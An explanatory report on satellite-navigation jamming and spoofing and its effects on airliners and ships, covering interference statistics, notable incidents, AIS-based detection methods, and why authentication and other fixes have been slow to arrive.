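Signal losses doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then levelled off, with no sign of a fall in 2025. The recorders count lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing, so spoofing could have fallen without showing in these figures. Airlines may also have reported less, or IATA may have revised its figures for 2023. Between August 2021 and December 2025, IATA's programme recorded about 1.5 million losses on some 30.7 million flights. One flight can lose the signal several times, and solar storms can also cause losses, so the total does not measure the number of attacks or affected flights.

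Of these measures, the broadcast and recorder data are the better guide to how much interference there is, but pilots' reports are better for learning its effects in the cockpit, because the quality figure can be 0 whether or not the crew had trouble.

### Patterns in the false positions

The false positions give a clue to why airliners receive them. Lo and colleagues mapped the tracks that spoofed aircraft appeared to fly. In Russia these were circles, semicircles, straight lines and an eleven-sided polygon, 2 to 11 kilometres across. In Myanmar there were six patterns on a single day in March 2025, mostly circles less than 200 metres wide. Near the India-Pakistan border the circles were around 300 metres wide, and the apparent speeds fell between those in Russia and Myanmar.

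No airliner flies in a circle 200 metres wide, so the researchers infer that whoever sent the signals meant them for something smaller and slower. They suggest cruise missiles and large drones in Russia, small military drones on the India-Pakistan border, and hobby-type drones in Myanmar, where opponents of the ruling junta use them. Part of the argument for Russia is that aircraft spoofed to Smolensk seem to circle at about 200 kilometres an hour, close to the cruising speed of a Shahed attack drone. But the paper elsewhere gives the speed as 200 knots, nearly twice as fast, which weakens the match. The inference that the signals were aimed at drones and missiles is still persuasive, because the size of the circles differs so much from one conflict to another.

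The airliners are bystanders, then, which helps explain why the interference is so persistent. The signals reach them because they fly high and within sight of the transmitters. In Myanmar the interference continued through the earthquake of 28 March 2025, when foreign rescue teams needed satellite navigation. Around Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, regular spoofing began in November 2024, and by March 2025 jamming reached about 250 kilometres. Some aircraft passing through lost their position, picked up a false one, lost that too and finally recovered the true one.

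### What fails on board

Crews may notice the interference in systems that seem unrelated to navigation. The table gives the main systems that IATA says may be affected, and the kind of accident that each failure makes more likely.

| System | Possible effect | Accident it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Position calculation | Less accurate, or shifted on the map | Flying into terrain |
| Satellite-based approaches | Guidance lost | Flying into terrain |
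| TAWS | False "pull up" calls, or no call at all | Flying into terrain |
| ADS-B | Position lost or false | Mid-air collision |
| TCAS | Lost | Mid-air collision |
| Text link and satellite communications | Lost | Mid-air collision |
| Runway overrun protection | Lost | Running off the runway |

These are possible effects, and what happens to a given aircraft depends on its receivers and how the manufacturer connected them. Berz also reproduces a list of operators' accounts from OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for pilots, dispatchers and controllers who work on international flights. It includes wind displays that fail, weather radar that can't detect thunderstorms, emergency beacons that would report the wrong place, and crews who could not stop their aircraft's systems from using GPS. Some crews broke off a landing at an unexpected point in the approach.

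The most worrying effects are on systems that should work without satellites. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, warns that interference can corrupt the receiver for the instrument landing system, one of the main fallbacks for a crew that has lost GPS. IFALPA suspects that modern aircraft pass satellite position and time between systems in ways that manufacturers have not fully documented. The bulletin gives no numbers, so it does not show that landing guidance often fails this way. But if a backup can fail from the same cause as the system it backs up, it gives less protection than it seems to, and a crew could discover the failure while on approach in cloud.

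Clock errors are less dramatic but can last longer, because an aircraft that has accepted a false time may keep it after its position is correct again. OPSGROUP says failures of the clock, the receiver and the flight computer's position may remain after the interference ends, so the text link to controllers may also stay unusable.

Berz ranks false terrain warnings as the most severe threat, because a crew that obeys one climbs steeply without telling anyone. Pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow the standard procedure, which for a terrain warning is to pull up at once, so spoofing can lead them to climb when they don't need to. Some crews have responded by switching the warning system off, as pilots often did in simulated attacks on such systems. IATA can't yet say how often any of this happens. Its recorder programme has only proposed an analysis of terrain warnings linked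 to interference.

Interference usually causes passengers delay and inconvenience. IFALPA (2026) mentions unplanned diversions, reduced separation between aircraft and temporary airspace closures. Of these, only reduced separation directly affects safety.

### Faults that outlast the interference

An aircraft's GPS receiver does not always recover as soon as the aircraft leaves an area of interference. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. An aircraft at cruising speed covers about 450 kilometres in that time, so one affected over the Black Sea can still have the problem when it reaches airspace without interference.

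SkAI Data Services, a company that tracks interference, followed 397 flights that were first spoofed over the Black Sea and then crossed Europe to the Atlantic. About 74% were broadcasting a good quality figure again after leaving the affected area, and roughly another 16% recovered over Europe. The remaining 10%, around 40 flights, were still broadcasting a quality figure of 0 when they entered oceanic airspace, hours after the spoofing.

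Arriving over the ocean without GPS is a problem because no ordinary radar or ground beacons are in range. An aircraft without GPS may not meet the navigation standard for crossing the North Atlantic and may have to take another route. A zero in the broadcast means that those flights had no GPS position they could rely on, though their inertial sensors may still have given the crew a good position that the broadcast leaves out.

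Some faults caused by interference can be cleared only on the ground. OPSGROUP notes that an aircraft may have to stay on the ground until engineers do a hard reset of its GPS receiver, and IFALPA recommends a reset after every flight on which the crew suspects interference. The number of flights inside a jammed region at a given moment therefore understates how many aircraft are flying with these faults.

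### The King Air crash in New Mexico

At a quarter past midnight on 14 May 2026, a King Air C90 air ambulance, a twin-engined turboprop, hit a mountain in New Mexico while flying from Roswell to collect a patient near Ruidoso. Both pilots and two flight nurses died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The jamming schedule had been announced in advance, and the crew's briefing included a notice that GPS might be unavailable over an area more than 200 nautical miles in radius.

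Eight minutes after take-off, the controller told the crew that the aircraft was 1,000 feet above its assigned altitude. The pilot replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS and would need a heading. The crew asked for a satellite-based approach, then changed the request to the instrument landing system because they had no GPS. The controller turned them north to line them up for it and asked a supervisor to have the jamming stopped. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS in the same few minutes, and one had trouble identifying a ground beacon and needed extra help.

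The supervisor contacted the military at about 00:05, and by 00:07 the aircraft's broadcasts had returned to normal. At 00:08 the crew said they could see Ruidoso and could continue visually, and the controller cleared them to do so. The Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, stood between them and the airport. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military that the aircraft was on a visual approach and that jamming could resume. The aircraft began its descent at about the same time. It climbed about 400 feet in its last minute, then struck the slope at about 9,950 feet.

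The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause, and the known facts support more than one explanation. Jamming prevented the crew from flying the approach they first wanted, added to their workload and led to the detour that put the mountains between them and the airport. But the jamming had stopped when they reported the town in sight and chose to fly by eye, on a clear night with no moon. A tracking device on board recorded GPS positions for the whole flight, so at least one receiver kept working. If the aircraft had a terrain warning system that relied on GPS, the renewed jamming could have disabled it for the last five minutes, but the NTSB has published nothing on that yet.

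Whatever the investigators conclude, this flight had fewer resources than an airliner has. The aircraft was also too light to be included in the IATA statistics that reassure airline passengers.

### Flight 8243 and the Commission president's flight

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, which crashed in Kazakhstan in December 2024, is missing from the same figures for a different reason. IATA (2025) describes it as a "downing" in a conflict zone and does not classify it as an accident. Gulf News' *Number of fatal air accidents 'rose sharply' in 2024* puts the dead at 38. Any loss of GPS on the way would have made the crew's task harder, but missile damage brought the aircraft down, so the deaths should be attributed to weapons rather than jamming. The case does show that missiles and jamming endanger civil flights in the same places, because armed forces that expect drones use both air defences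 and jammers against them.

Blame is hardest to assign when the evidence concerns one flight. In September 2025, a photograph caption in TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* (2025) said that "suspected Russian jamming" had disabled GPS on an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The attribution is disputed. The suspicion was natural after months of well-documented interference from Russia, and IATA told a conference of regulators in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)* (2026) that armed forces are the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, but neither fact is evidence of what happened on that flight.

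Tracing a lost signal to a culprit takes several pieces of evidence. The first step is to rule out a fault on board, which is why the Swedish agency asks airlines to code technical failures separately. The aircraft's own broadcasts can help, because steady good quality until landing would count heavily against serious jamming. If the quality did drop, other aircraft nearby should show the same drop. Even then, a cluster of bad figures shows only that something interfered, and finding the transmitter takes measurements like those of the six Baltic governments. Once the transmitter is found, it may still be unclear who was operating it and whether they meant to affect aircraft.

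Guesses about the source of interference can be very wrong. Berz describes a case from March 2021, when aircraft over the Netherlands, Belgium and France lost satellite navigation for a few hours, far from any war and in some of the busiest airspace in Europe. The interference affected 93 aircraft and came from a private yacht in the south-west of the Netherlands, where maintenance staff had accidentally switched on a jammer meant to keep paparazzi drones away.

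## What has interference with satellite navigation done to ships?

Ships face the same jamming and spoofing as aircraft, and it has probably contributed to at least one serious accident at sea. On 10 May 2025 the *MSC Antonia*, a container ship of about 75,000 tons, ran aground on shoals west of Jeddah, in the Red Sea. The positions it broadcast over AIS had made large jumps beforehand, at one point to some 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The ship stayed aground for more than five weeks. It lost 46 containers and another 305 were damaged, according to JCtrans' *MSC Container Ship Crosses Bab el-Mandeb for First Time in 18 Months* (2025), which relays Lloyd's List but misdates the grounding by a year. Raymaker and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put the cost of salvage, recovery and disruption in the millions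 of dollars.

There is fairly good evidence that the ship received false signals. gCaptain reported that UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a Royal Navy office that collects reports from merchant ships, had said the day before that vessels in the Red Sea were reporting hours of GPS interference. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* says the tracking company Pole Star Global found signs that false signals had fed wrong positions into the ship's navigation system. The operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing.

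It is harder to establish that the false signals caused the grounding. AIS data show the position a ship broadcast, not where its officers believed it was. No officer would steer by a position 80 kilometres inland, but a crew that rejects such a position has to find another, and relying on an estimate from heading and speed can also put a ship on a reef. A false position that moves smoothly across open water is more dangerous because it may look right. Spoofing is the most likely explanation, but establishing how it led to the grounding would take the ship's own records and the crew's testimony.

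Raymaker and colleagues found that ships had reported the same false track months earlier. On 21 January 2025 the reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped to a straight line off Port Sudan, across the Red Sea from Jeddah. At least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. These tracks matched the latitude of the *MSC Antonia*'s false track to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre, which suggests that the same source was still operating, or operating again, almost four months later. The researchers argue that continuous monitoring could have warned mariners. But UKMTO had publicised the interference the day before the grounding, so a better map of the interference would help only if crews navigated differently inside the marked area.

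### Finding spoofing in ships' broadcasts

The January match came from a search of AIS data from more than 367,000 ships worldwide between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Most of the data came from Spire Global, whose satellites pick up AIS signals.

The researchers first examined each ship separately. They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, to predict the ship's next position assuming constant speed and heading, and updated the estimate with each new report. A ship making 15 knots covers about 1.4 kilometres in three minutes, so they flagged any report more than 5 kilometres from the prediction. This limit is well above ordinary GPS errors, which reach a few hundred metres. They also flagged speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. To exclude brief glitches, they required at least 70% of a ship's positions over 30 minutes to be implausible,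 and they ended an episode only after two clean hours. This left 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes.

One ship's impossible track may only mean a broken transponder, so the second stage looked for ships that went wrong together. For each episode, the researchers drew a line from the ship's last believable position to its next one. Where the lines of several ships crossed close together, the ships had probably jumped to or from the same area. The researchers grouped crossings within 50 kilometres of one another, roughly the distance at which a transmitter on shore can reach a ship. They discarded ships whose errors never overlapped with anyone else's. They then graded the 31 hotspots that remained:

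| Grade | Hotspots | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Black Sea (4), East Asian seas (6), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Hormuz | Distinctive pattern, plus outside reports |
| Newly identified | 9 | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | Distinctive pattern only |
| Suggestive | 9 | Rivers in China and Russia (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic | Weaker pattern shared by several ships |

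The first two grades make up the 22 hotspots with strong evidence of spoofing. The Black Sea was the worst, with between 902 and 2,297 ships affected. The lower figure counts only ships that met the strict 30-minute rule, and the higher one counts every ship with at least one implausible position. A cruise ship that can carry 1,699 people repeatedly appeared to sail in circles off Sochi. Ships off Gaza appeared to be at Queen Alia airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting.

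The researchers call their results a lower bound, because their rules exclude small displacements, short episodes and any interference that affects only one ship. That holds only if the hotspots are real, and nobody has a record of the ships' true positions to check them against. The paper's reviewers noted that it therefore gives no rate of false alarms or missed cases. The indirect checks are reassuring, though. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method never flagged more than 1% of ships. All 31 hotspots also remained when the researchers varied the 5-kilometre limit from 2 to 10 kilometres. The results depend more on the 70% rule, since raising it to 90% left only 17 hotspots. The data also cover less than three months, and AIS cannot show who was transmitting the interference.

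Some of the grades are debatable. For example, one of the Baltic hotspots is centred on the coast of Kaliningrad, where others had already observed spoofing. That makes it less new than its grade implies, but better supported.

The Gulf of Mexico case is probably the weakest of the 22. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there seemed to jump due north, south, east or west, some of them by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues suspect a transmitter on the coast or in the air, perhaps part of a US military test. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar detector that discards jumps of this kind. An error in only the latitude of a message would move a ship due north or south on the map, even if its receiver was working perfectly. Raymaker and colleagues found the same event in a separate US government feed, which makes a decoding fault less likely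 unless the two feeds share receivers. But only 13 ships met the strict rule, and a spoofer would be more likely to make ships appear in one place or along one track.

### Errors that have nothing to do with interference

Ordinary faults in AIS cause far more strange positions than interference does. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, examined about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 ships around South Korea in November and December 2024.

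Many faults arise after the receiver has computed a correct position. Sometimes two ships broadcast the same identity number, and software that joins their reports into a single track shows one ship jumping back and forth between two places. This affected 144 ships and nearly a million messages. Another 2.4 million messages, from about a third of all the ships, were old reports that the network had resent with a new time, which made the ships seem to sail backwards.

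After removing both kinds of message, Park and colleagues still had about a million positions that implied impossible movement. About 870,000 of these came from just 76 ships with persistent faults. One ship showed the same patch of stray positions on all 47 days it reported. The researchers then kept only cases where several ships' positions went wrong in the same area at the same time. That left 424 positions, about one in 2,400, from 134 ships in 48 events.

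Jamming has to be detected differently, because a ship that loses its position may stop reporting it. About 65% of the ships had at least one unusually long gap in their reports, mostly for routine reasons. Park and colleagues therefore counted only gaps that several neighbouring ships shared while the network kept receiving reports from others, and found 98 such events. On 26 December, for instance, five ships southwest of Jeju island stopped reporting at the same time for 16 minutes, while 356 others within about 150 kilometres continued.

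Even the 48 events that passed every filter are only candidates. In Park and colleagues' example, the reported positions of two ships repeatedly jumped about 200 metres while a third ship nearby was unaffected. Raymaker and colleagues would have ignored jumps that small as normal GPS error. South Korea's military announced GPS jamming during the period, but nobody has matched any of the events to an announced incident.

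Where traffic is dense, position jumps shared by several ships can also be misleading. The detector built by Winkel and colleagues flags cases where at least two ships appear to jump from the same area, about 10 kilometres across, to within about 10 metres of each other. It found plausible spoofing around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk and Haifa, and in the Black Sea. It also flagged ships near Amsterdam every day, some of which seemed to have jumped to Africa, but the researchers treat these cases as probable data faults.

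### Ships that falsify their own positions

When only one ship has an impossible track, its crew may also be falsifying its position. The tanker *Hyperion*, which the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, broadcast false positions inland near Vladivostok. Raymaker and colleagues attribute these positions to the ship itself, because other vessels on the same route at the same time showed nothing unusual.

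A crew can hide a port visit by broadcasting a false position instead of switching AIS off, which insurers and ports treat as a sign of illegal trade. The false position is meant to deceive distant observers, such as regulators and companies that track oil cargoes. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships did this during their study. The range is wide because, as in the Black Sea, the low figure comes from a strict rule and the high figure from a loose one. Some of these cases may also be mistaken, since other ships sometimes broadcast a sanctioned ship's identity number.

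The false positions probably came from outside spoofing, although a group of ships could in theory produce the same effect by agreeing to falsify their positions together. The typical hotspot contained ships of five types from 30 flag states, and about 72% of them followed the same false pattern. To coordinate this, their owners would have had to cooperate across dozens of countries for no obvious purpose.

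The opposite mistake is harder to rule out, because if someone spoofed a single ship from outside, its AIS record could look just like that of a ship whose crew was falsifying its own reports. Raymaker, Park and Winkel and their colleagues all exclude such cases, for good reason. Their counts therefore measure interference that affects everything in an area, and provide almost no evidence about attacks on one chosen ship, the kind that attacker effort protects against least.

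The UK Department for Transport warned in an open letter that false AIS reports also undermine emergency response and coordination between ships, according to VesselTracker (2026).

### The Strait of Hormuz before the war

Raymaker and colleagues also found persistent spoofing near the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026, although the hotspot's centre is off Abu Dhabi, some 250 kilometres from the strait. The finding shows that ships in the Gulf were already receiving false positions. The researchers also cite it as proof that such monitoring has predictive value, but many hotspots persist without a war following.

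Official advisories describe repeated episodes before the war. In May 2025 UKMTO reported interference in the strait that lasted several hours. The ship insurer Steamship Mutual told its members that the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which works with multinational naval forces in the region, saw no connection between this and the interference in the Red Sea.

Just after midnight on 17 June 2025, the tanker *Front Eagle*, carrying about two million barrels of crude oil, turned sharply right in the Gulf of Oman and collided with the tanker *Adalynn*. Both ships caught fire, and the United Arab Emirates coast guard rescued the *Adalynn*'s 24 crew. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that someone was interfering with GPS in the area at the time. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* adds that the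 ship had falsely appeared to be in Iran before the collision. Windward sells ship-tracking services, so it has an interest in the subject.

Both accounts rest on tracking data, not on a casualty investigation. They show that the *Front Eagle* had met interference, but not that either crew relied on a false position when it changed course. Both crews could still use radar and a lookout to avoid each other. Interference may have distracted them or made the AIS display confusing, but there is not yet enough evidence to call it the cause.

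Reports of interference rose again from 3 October 2025, while Qatar was repairing what it called a "technical fault in GPS", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025). JMIC thought increased military activity probably explained the interference in the Gulf. On 5 February, three weeks before the war, JMIC (2026) relayed ships' reports of higher levels of interference in the strait.

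### The Strait of Hormuz during the war

On 28 February UKMTO (2026) warned ships to expect disruption to AIS and navigation. By 6 March JMIC (2026) was describing severe spoofing, with shifted positions, AIS anomalies and intermittent loss of signal. It advised crews to check GPS against radar ranges and visual bearings, and to put more people on the bridge in narrow waters. JMIC was especially worried about anchorages, where many ships were waiting close together with unreliable position data. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March AIS maps showed ships heading for the strait in long straight lines that they were not following.

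Traffic through the strait had almost stopped by then. JMIC counted 4 commercial ships in 24 hours, compared with the usual average of about 138. It attributed the drop to security threats, insurance limits and uncertainty, so interference explains little of it.

By 3 May JMIC (2026) was describing interference as sporadic and below its March level. The most complete figures come from UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), issued on 28 August. They cover the Red Sea and the Gulf of Oman as well as the Gulf:

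| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Ships' reports of interference since 1 January | 618 |
| Ships' reports in the latest 30 days | 24 |
| Anomalous AIS positions in the latest 7 days | 26,358 |
| Incidents linked to the US-Iran conflict since 1 January | 83 |
| Reports of damage to ships in and around the strait since 1 January | 63 |

The first three figures measure different things. One ship can send hundreds of false positions in an afternoon, while its captain files one report or none. In December 2025 UKMTO (2025) had received only one report in about five weeks, although AIS showed heavy interference near Port Sudan. Captains evidently report interference as inconsistently as airline pilots do. The AIS count, however, can be too high because it can include unaffected ships. In October 2025 UKMTO (2025) was flagging any commercial ship above 1,000 gross tons that seemed to exceed 25 knots,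 a speed that some container ships can nearly reach. But UKMTO found that the reports and the AIS anomalies were concentrated in the same places, which makes both more credible as evidence of where interference occurs.

The war also made AIS data less complete. UKMTO counted 204 passages through the strait in the last week of August, but only about 60 of the ships appeared on AIS. The others had presumably switched it off to make themselves harder to target. AIS data therefore missed about 70% of the traffic, and ships lost one means of seeing each other.

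UKMTO concluded that physical attack was a greater concern than electronic disruption, and the damage figures support this. Interference mostly made an already dangerous passage harder. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports a survey of mariners in which over 80% of those who had been in the Persian Gulf had experienced interference with GNSS or AIS. Among respondents, 70% reported effects on the electronic chart and 51% on radar. Many of the radar problems probably involved satellite data shown on the radar screen. Crews need to know which parts of their backup navigation depend on GPS.

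### Long Beach, 29 January 2026

Interference also affects ships far from any war. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships off southern California reported losing GPS, six of them in the area that the Los Angeles and Long Beach vessel traffic service monitors. Some lost GPS on every receiver and others on only one of two, for between a few minutes and almost an hour, according to the minutes of the LA/LB Harbor Safety Committee (2026). Ships at anchor noticed nothing, and the harbour pilots said they could keep working. The US Coast Guard named a GPS test as the likely cause and reported no harm.

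Using other records, Haley and Goward (2026) report in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* that one container ship's broadcasts briefly implied a speed of more than 100 knots. Aircraft and fixed ground stations recorded anomalies within the same hour, over an area more than 100 miles across. Haley and Goward think the most likely source was a scheduled test at the Point Mugu sea range, up the coast from Los Angeles. The position jumps look like spoofing, but a receiver that is losing its signals can also produce wildly wrong positions.

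The search by Raymaker and colleagues would probably have missed this event, because the largest jumps lasted only a few minutes and the strict rule requires 30. Short episodes in peaceful waters may therefore be more common than the map of hotspots suggests.

The weather that night was clear and visibility was good, but several of the ships were close together in the traffic lanes. The Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of GPS tests, but interference is so uncommon in the Americas that Haley and Goward suspect many mariners did not know about this one.

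## Why do known weaknesses stay open for decades?

American officials worried about jamming and spoofing long before airliners and ships routinely encountered them. In October 1997 a presidential commission on infrastructure examined a government plan to make GPS the country's only radio navigation system by 2010, and recommended assessing the risks before anyone shut down the alternatives. The Department of Transportation's Volpe Center did the assessment, and its *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001) concluded that an attacker could jam GPS or make a receiver "produce misleading information".

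The department released the report on 10 September 2001, more than three years after the White House ordered it. Security concerns had delayed publication for many months, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001). The rail union BLET reported that the department's agencies then agreed with all the recommendations and the Secretary of Transportation endorsed them. Even so, no global satellite system offered authentication to the public until nearly 24 years after the report's release.

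| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 1997 | US presidential commission asks for a risk assessment before the country relies on GPS alone |
| September 2001 | US government releases the Volpe Center's warning |
| 2010 | United States switches off Loran-C, a ground-based system that could have served as a backup |
| 2013 | First design and proof of concept for Galileo authentication |
| 2016–2018 | Authentication becomes part of Galileo's planned service |
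| November 2021 | Public test broadcasts begin |
| May 2023 | A white paper proposes a comparable service for GPS |
| 24 July 2025 | EU declares Galileo authentication operational |
| December 2025 | Newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must carry equipment that supports it |
| July 2026 | Galileo plans to authenticate GPS data as well; GPS itself still offers civil users no authentication |

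Engineering accounts for about half of the gap. The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) describes twelve years of specification, test transmissions, refinement and accreditation. For almost four of those years, receiver manufacturers could try the service on live signals, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency. The first twelve years of the gap passed before this design existed.

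### What Galileo's authentication does

Galileo satellites now send codes with their navigation data so that a receiver can check that the data came from Galileo unaltered. The signal has little spare capacity, so the codes are short, and the satellites release the key behind them only about half a minute later. A receiver stores the data and codes until the key arrives, then checks that they match. A forger can't produce the right codes while the key is secret, and the receiver rejects any code that arrives after its key is released. Each key is mathematically linked to the earlier ones, back to a key that carries a full digital signature. The receiver needs a roughly accurate clock to tell whether a code arrived before its key was released.

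These codes protect the data but not their time of arrival, so authentic data that arrive late still produce a wrong position. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges in *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) that OSNMA neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming, though it helps equipment recognise data that fail the check. A second service will authenticate the ranging signal itself, but Galileo's engineers are still qualifying its critical parts, according to the Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

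Trucks got authenticated satellite navigation before aircraft did. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph that supports Galileo's authentication service. Tachographs record driving time, which some drivers and haulage firms have a motive to falsify, so a position that is harder to fake helps inspectors. The EU could make this rule without international agreement and limit it to new vehicles. A truck can also keep driving safely if its tachograph wrongly rejects a genuine signal.

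Aviation has none of these advantages. Standards bodies are now adding Galileo authentication to the standards for civil aviation receivers, which the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* calls the first step towards adoption. Manufacturers would then have to build and certify receivers, and airlines would have to install them. The examples in the Centre's review of the service's first year were tachographs, timing receivers, Romanian patrol vessels and chips for small devices, and none was a certified aircraft receiver.

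A US government advisory board has recommended a comparable service for GPS, according to *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS. The proposed service would work for receivers that can connect to the internet, which suits phones better than older ships or aircraft over the ocean.

### Long equipment lives and certification

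ADS-B shows how hard it is to correct a design after people have started buying equipment built to it. The FAA published its ADS-B rule in 2010 and gave aircraft owners until 2020 to comply. When Costin and Francillon described the system's lack of authentication in 2012, most owners had not yet installed the equipment, but manufacturers were already building it to the published format. Regulators kept that format, and changing it now would require owners to pay a second time.

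Much of the benefit of a change would also come late. Until almost the whole fleet had changed, controllers and other aircraft would have to accept unsigned messages, so a forger could still impersonate an aircraft with the old equipment or invent one. Signing would protect each aircraft that adopted it against impersonation, if receivers knew to expect a signature from it.

Fixing known weaknesses in older aircraft could take a very long time, because these aircraft get new electronics one upgrade at a time, on the owner's schedule. Boeing built its last 757 in 2004. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post, reports that the FAA published security conditions for new Honeywell electronics on the 757-200 on 1 June 2026.

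The 757 notice also shows how certification adds work. The FAA issues "special conditions" when its ordinary rules do not cover an unusual design feature. The applicant proposes a way to meet them and supplies a risk assessment, FAA engineers examine the aircraft's architecture, and tests must show that the protections work before the FAA gives approval. The US Government Accountability Office describes this process in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). Case-by-case approvals can require extra data from applicants and further FAA analysis before the two sides settle which requirements apply, according to *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026).

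Even a firm order to change one instrument, with an obvious reason and fixed deadlines, takes years to carry out. Aircraft in the United States must get new or upgraded radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, because regulators have opened neighbouring radio spectrum to other users. The deadlines are 2030 and 2034, according to Airways.

Some security repairs go faster. In January 2025 Canada's aviation authority ordered a correction to certain Bombardier aircraft whose network connections lacked protection against unauthorised access. By February 2026 the FAA had adopted a final rule requiring owners and operators to put locks on those connections, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). One manufacturer was responsible for the design, and each aircraft could be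 fixed without changing any other.

### Worldwide agreement, crowded channels and keys

Aircraft and ships cross borders, so everyone has to use the same signal formats. ICAO agrees standards, but each of its 193 member states then has to write them into its own rules and enforce them. Brazil's aviation regulator set up a cybersecurity committee in 2023, in line with ICAO guidance, and its rules now require airlines and airports to protect critical computer systems, according to the *Cybersecurity Annual Report 2025* from the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body. Brazil could do this alone because it regulates the companies involved. But if it added signatures to ADS-B alone, visiting aircraft would still broadcast in the old format and receivers abroad would not recognise the new one.

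Shipping has the same problem with AIS, which the IMO made compulsory. In 2017 the IMO encouraged its member states to ensure that shipping companies cover cyber risks in their safety management from 2021. A company can follow that advice with training and better-protected computers, but it cannot on its own authenticate the AIS messages it receives from other ships.

Digital signatures are also hard to fit into ADS-B. Each message is 112 bits long, and only 56 of those carry the report. A common modern signature is 512 bits long, so it would fill at least ten more messages. An aircraft sends about 42 position, velocity and identity messages every ten seconds. Signing each one would increase its traffic more than tenfold, on a channel it shares with transponder and TCAS replies. Signing them in ten-second batches would add only about a quarter, but a receiver that missed one message could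 not check the batch, and a controller could not be sure of any position until the batch was complete.

Galileo's delayed keys avoid much of this traffic, and ADS-B could in principle use the same method. But Galileo has a single operator that holds the secret keys, and receivers only need to download the matching public keys from a website. On ADS-B, tens of thousands of aircraft send messages, and each would need its own secret key. Someone would have to certify which public key belonged to which aircraft, and cancel a key if it were stolen or the aircraft were sold. Giving every aircraft the same secret key would be simpler, but anyone who extracted it from one unit could forge messages from any aircraft.

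States would also have to trust each other's keys. Latvia would need to accept keys that Russia had issued to Russian aircraft, despite the ICAO Assembly's finding against Russia. A government that wanted to send fake aircraft signals could issue valid keys for them. Authentication would still keep out individuals and criminals, who might otherwise benefit most from cheaper tools, but it would do less against the armed forces behind most of today's interference.

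### Who pays and who is harmed

In 2022, interference around Dallas airport delayed more than 230 departures and forced pilots to rely on ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) attributes this to spoofing. Airlines and passengers bore the losses from the delays, but the FAA would have to pay for equipment that detects such interference as it happens. FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason the agency doesn't have this equipment. Without it, the FAA investigates only after somebody reports a problem.

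In a 2001 report, the Volpe Center warned that backups would be expensive for both government and users, and left the transport community to decide how much risk to accept and how to fund any reduction. At the public meeting on the report, Patrick Reines of the avionics company Honeywell asked how to keep the process from "being dragged out through years and years of debate", according to Aviation Today. Honeywell sold equipment that might have benefited from a quick decision, but his concern was reasonable. An airline that paid for authenticated signals would get little benefit until others did the same, and a military that jams drones doesn't pay for the effects on airliners. When no single party gains enough from a repair to pay for it, each saves money by waiting, even if all of them would benefit.

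### How "unlikely" delays repair

The Volpe Center judged the more serious consequences of losing GPS "very unlikely", and thought that awareness, planning and backups could avoid them. Its engineers acknowledged that they had not assigned likelihoods to the possible attacks. The advice was sensible, but an agency with a limited budget can easily take "very unlikely" as a reason to put off the preparation that the judgment assumed.

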